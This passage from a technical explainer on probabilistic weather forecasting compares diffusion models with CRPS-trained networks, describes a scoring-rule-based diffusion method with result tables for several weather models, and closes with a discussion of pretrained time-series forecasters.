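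They also applied the shuffling test, reordering the forecasts separately at each station. This barely changed the energy score but clearly changed the variogram score, so the diffusion model had learned some dependence, although not enough to beat the random draws. Wrong spreads at individual stations could explain part of the deficit, because they also affect the variogram score.

In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the gap remained even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data. Howard and Barnes measured each forecaster's improvement over random draws on both scores. The improvement in variogram score was 0.91 times the improvement in CRPS for an ensemble that used the true equations, but only 0.75 times for a diffusion model with the same average spread. The experiments didn't include a CRPS-trained network, so they don't show which training method learns dependence better.

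### Diffusion trained with a scoring rule

*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by giving a CRPS-trained network a noisy version of the future as an extra input. In flow-matching notation, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a context and the future y that followed it. Draw Gaussian noise z and a number t between 0 and 1, and compute x_t = (1 − t) · z + t · y.
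2. Give the network the context, x_t and t, along with a fresh set of random numbers for each forecast. It outputs M forecasts of the clean future, all based on the same x_t.
3. Compute the fair CRPS of these forecasts against y, and adjust the weights to lower it.

Given the noisy value of 1.5 from the earlier example, with equal shares of signal and noise, an ordinary denoiser returns only the average clean value, 1.44. The new network should instead return values that vary between samples, with a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.51. At t = 0, the extra input is pure noise and contains no information about the future, so the task is the same as in plain CRPS training. The forecaster can therefore start at t = 0 and produce a sample in one pass.

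Park and colleagues apply CRPS to each value separately, which does not guarantee that a one-pass forecast has the correct dependence between values. In principle, many small denoising steps would recover that dependence, because the result would then depend only on the average clean value for each noisy input, and correct marginal distributions determine that average.

The extra tasks are meant to reduce overfitting. When Park and colleagues trained networks on plain CRPS to forecast three or five days ahead in one step, performance on validation data improved at first and then worsened, while the training loss kept falling. Adding noisy futures reduced the overfitting. Restricting them to pure noise brought it back, which suggests that the partial information about the future had helped.

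The matched tests used two network designs, FGN and FourCastNet 3, on a coarse global grid. The table gives CRPS after normalization for forecasts made in one pass.

| Time ahead | FGN, plain CRPS | FGN, with denoising tasks | FourCastNet 3, plain CRPS | FourCastNet 3, with denoising tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.0581 | 0.0577 | 0.0736 | 0.0735 |
| 1 day | 0.0792 | 0.0778 | 0.0967 | 0.0942 |
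| 3 days | 0.1868 | 0.1692 | 0.1915 | 0.1759 |
| 5 days | 0.2463 | 0.2290 | 0.2452 | 0.2283 |

The denoising tasks reduced CRPS by 7% to 9% at three and five days but by less than 1% at 12 hours. However, a forecaster can reach three days by taking six 12-hour steps. The next table compares these options for the FGN design.

| Step length and training | CRPS at 3 days | CRPS at 9 days | Evaluations for 9 days |
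|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, plain CRPS | 0.1420 | 0.2391 | 18 |
| 12 hours, with denoising tasks | 0.1419 | 0.2391 | 18 |
| 3 days, plain CRPS | 0.1868 | 0.2557 | 3 |
| 3 days, with denoising tasks | 0.1692 | 0.2451 | 3 |

Short steps were more accurate with either loss, and with short steps the denoising tasks made almost no difference. They mainly reduced the error of long steps, which could be useful when computation is limited. For weather, at least, taking short steps and feeding each sample back into the model worked better than taking one long step.

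Park and colleagues also tested two larger models with 84 weather variables. The denoising tasks lowered CRPS in 93.7% of comparisons for MOSAIC, which was trained from scratch, and in 82.0% for U-Cast, which used the tasks only in a brief final stage of training. Spread-skill ratios moved closer to 1 for both models.

| CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
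| ECMWF physical ensemble | 24.1 | 59.3 | 263.8 |
| GenCast | 20.2 | 54.3 | 253.6 |
| MOSAIC, plain CRPS | 22.7 | 58.3 | 261.0 |
| MOSAIC, with denoising tasks | 21.9 | 56.7 | 257.6 |
| U-Cast, plain CRPS | 20.4 | 56.1 | 260.1 |
| U-Cast, with denoising tasks | 20.4 | 56.1 | 259.5 |

GenCast has the lowest CRPS in every column, so training on the score does not always beat ordinary diffusion. But GenCast's setup differs from those of MOSAIC and U-Cast, so only the comparisons within each of those two models isolate the effect of the loss.

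The denoising tasks helped more when the data changed. Park and colleagues ran the ERA5-trained MOSAIC on ECMWF's operational weather estimates without retraining it. The share of comparisons in which it beat the physical ensemble fell from 99.5% to 58.4% with plain CRPS training, but only from 100% to 86.8% with the denoising tasks.

### Large pretrained time-series models

General-purpose forecasters, which are trained on many unrelated series, differ in a similar way. Sundial learns by flow matching and generates sample paths. Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai 2 output quantiles, which a network can learn by minimizing the quantile loss, an approximation to CRPS. Rankings on the GIFT-Eval benchmark can't isolate the effect of this difference, because the models also differ in size and training data. A fair test would attach both kinds of output to the same pretrained network, as Adler and colleagues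 did with quantiles and several explicit distributions.

GIFT-Eval's CRPS also does not measure how well Sundial captures dependence between time steps. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes that forecasts with a low CRPS but a poor energy score can still be suitable for intervals at individual times. They are risky for questions about thresholds, such as whether demand will exceed capacity for several hours in a row. Unlike quantile outputs, Sundial's sample paths can be used to answer such a question directly, but the answer's accuracy depends on how well Sundial has learned the dependence between steps.
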